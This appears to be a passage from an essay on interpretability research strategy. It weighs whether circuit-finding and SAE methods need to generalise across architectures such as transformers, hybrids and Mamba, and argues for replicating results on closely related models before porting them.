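All of this assumes that studying more architectures is worthwhile. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher StefanHex is not very worried about methods that work on only one architecture. StefanHex thinks the main obstacle is understanding even one system that produces language at the level of GPT-2 or above, since nobody can write an ordinary program that does this, and expects the first such system to be much harder to understand than the second. StefanHex doesn't think an image classifier such as InceptionV1 counts as the first, because it seems much less capable.

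One commenter replies that today's language models may not lead to the most powerful future systems, in which case methods tied closely to them would provide less than safety researchers need. Another agrees with StefanHex about priorities but values generality as a sign of quality, because a method that doesn't rely on one design is more likely to find the algorithm a network learned than a detail of how that design implements it. StefanHex also allows that generality may be a sign of a principled method.

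A third commenter suggests that researchers may need to understand only one model at each level of capability, as long as they can persuade developers to use it. This would make ports less urgent, but developers would have to accept any extra cost or loss of performance. Developers already change designs for efficiency, as they have done by adopting hybrids and mixture-of-experts models.

Automation might also weaken the case for general findings, because if software could quickly find the circuits in every new model, researchers would have less need to predict those circuits from older models. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are similar, and in what respects, to make sense of so many results.

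StefanHex is probably right that a team with one good opportunity to understand a capable transformer should not give it up to make its tools more general. But teams often don't face such a strict choice, because studying a second architecture can help explain the first. In a transformer, attention layers both prepare a search and carry it out, which makes the two steps hard to separate. A hybrid can leave the preparation to recurrent layers, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest where to look for that step in a transformer. The field's history also gives some reason for optimism that methods can transfer between architectures. As Barez and colleagues note, circuit analysis began with convolutional image networks, and researchers later developed many of its present techniques for transformers.

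StefanHex makes a related argument about larger models. Methods such as SAEs rely on mathematical structure in a network, not on a list of human concepts, so they probably won't suddenly fail on the next model, although their assumptions might break someday. By the same reasoning, it is useful to ask whether a method's assumptions still hold in a new architecture. Researchers can sometimes check this directly and with little effort before attempting a full port.

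### The value of plain replications

Repeating a study on a similar model can teach a good deal about whether the original result was right, though little about universality across architectures. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a model trained with another random seed.

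Suppose a researcher gives a published circuit a 70% chance of being real. A replication on another seed succeeds 90% of the time if the circuit is real and 20% of the time if it is an artefact. The replication then provides an expected 0.35 bits of information about reliability, which is more than the study without attention provided about universality, and it may take only a few days. It therefore makes sense to replicate a surprising result on a closely related model first, and to port it to a distant architecture if it replicates.

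There is good reason to doubt a single analysis, because its result can depend on choices that a careful researcher could make either way. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) searched for circuits in one model, on one task, while varying choices such as how to disable a component and how to score the output. Every option came from a published implementation. On a measure where lower means more stable, circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27, and random sets of components of the same size scored 0.42. The circuits therefore carried some information, but they also changed considerably with these choices.

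Even the comparison of Pythia and Mamba changed between versions. In Wang and colleagues' first version, the average match was 0.81 for retrained SAEs, 0.76 for the seed variant and 0.74 for Mamba. The drop due to architecture was 0.02, less than half the 0.044 in the published version. In both versions, reseeding lowered the match more than changing the architecture did, so the qualitative conclusion held. An independent replication would show whether the remaining difference is as stable.

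Replications also matter for systems already in use. Herbst and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts designs as the dominant choice for scaling language models, so a company that monitors such a model needs to know whether its probes work on it. An unsurprising success is useful to that company even if it hardly changes anyone's view of universality. The study should measure what the company needs to know, such as error rates on realistic text and the effect of steering on other abilities. Whisper's steering results on Chinese speech show the risk of testing too narrowly.

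Finally, replications are good training. Someone who looks for induction heads in another small transformer can compare each step with published results, and will usually notice a bug because the numbers don't match. In a new architecture, the same bug could be mistaken for a discovery.
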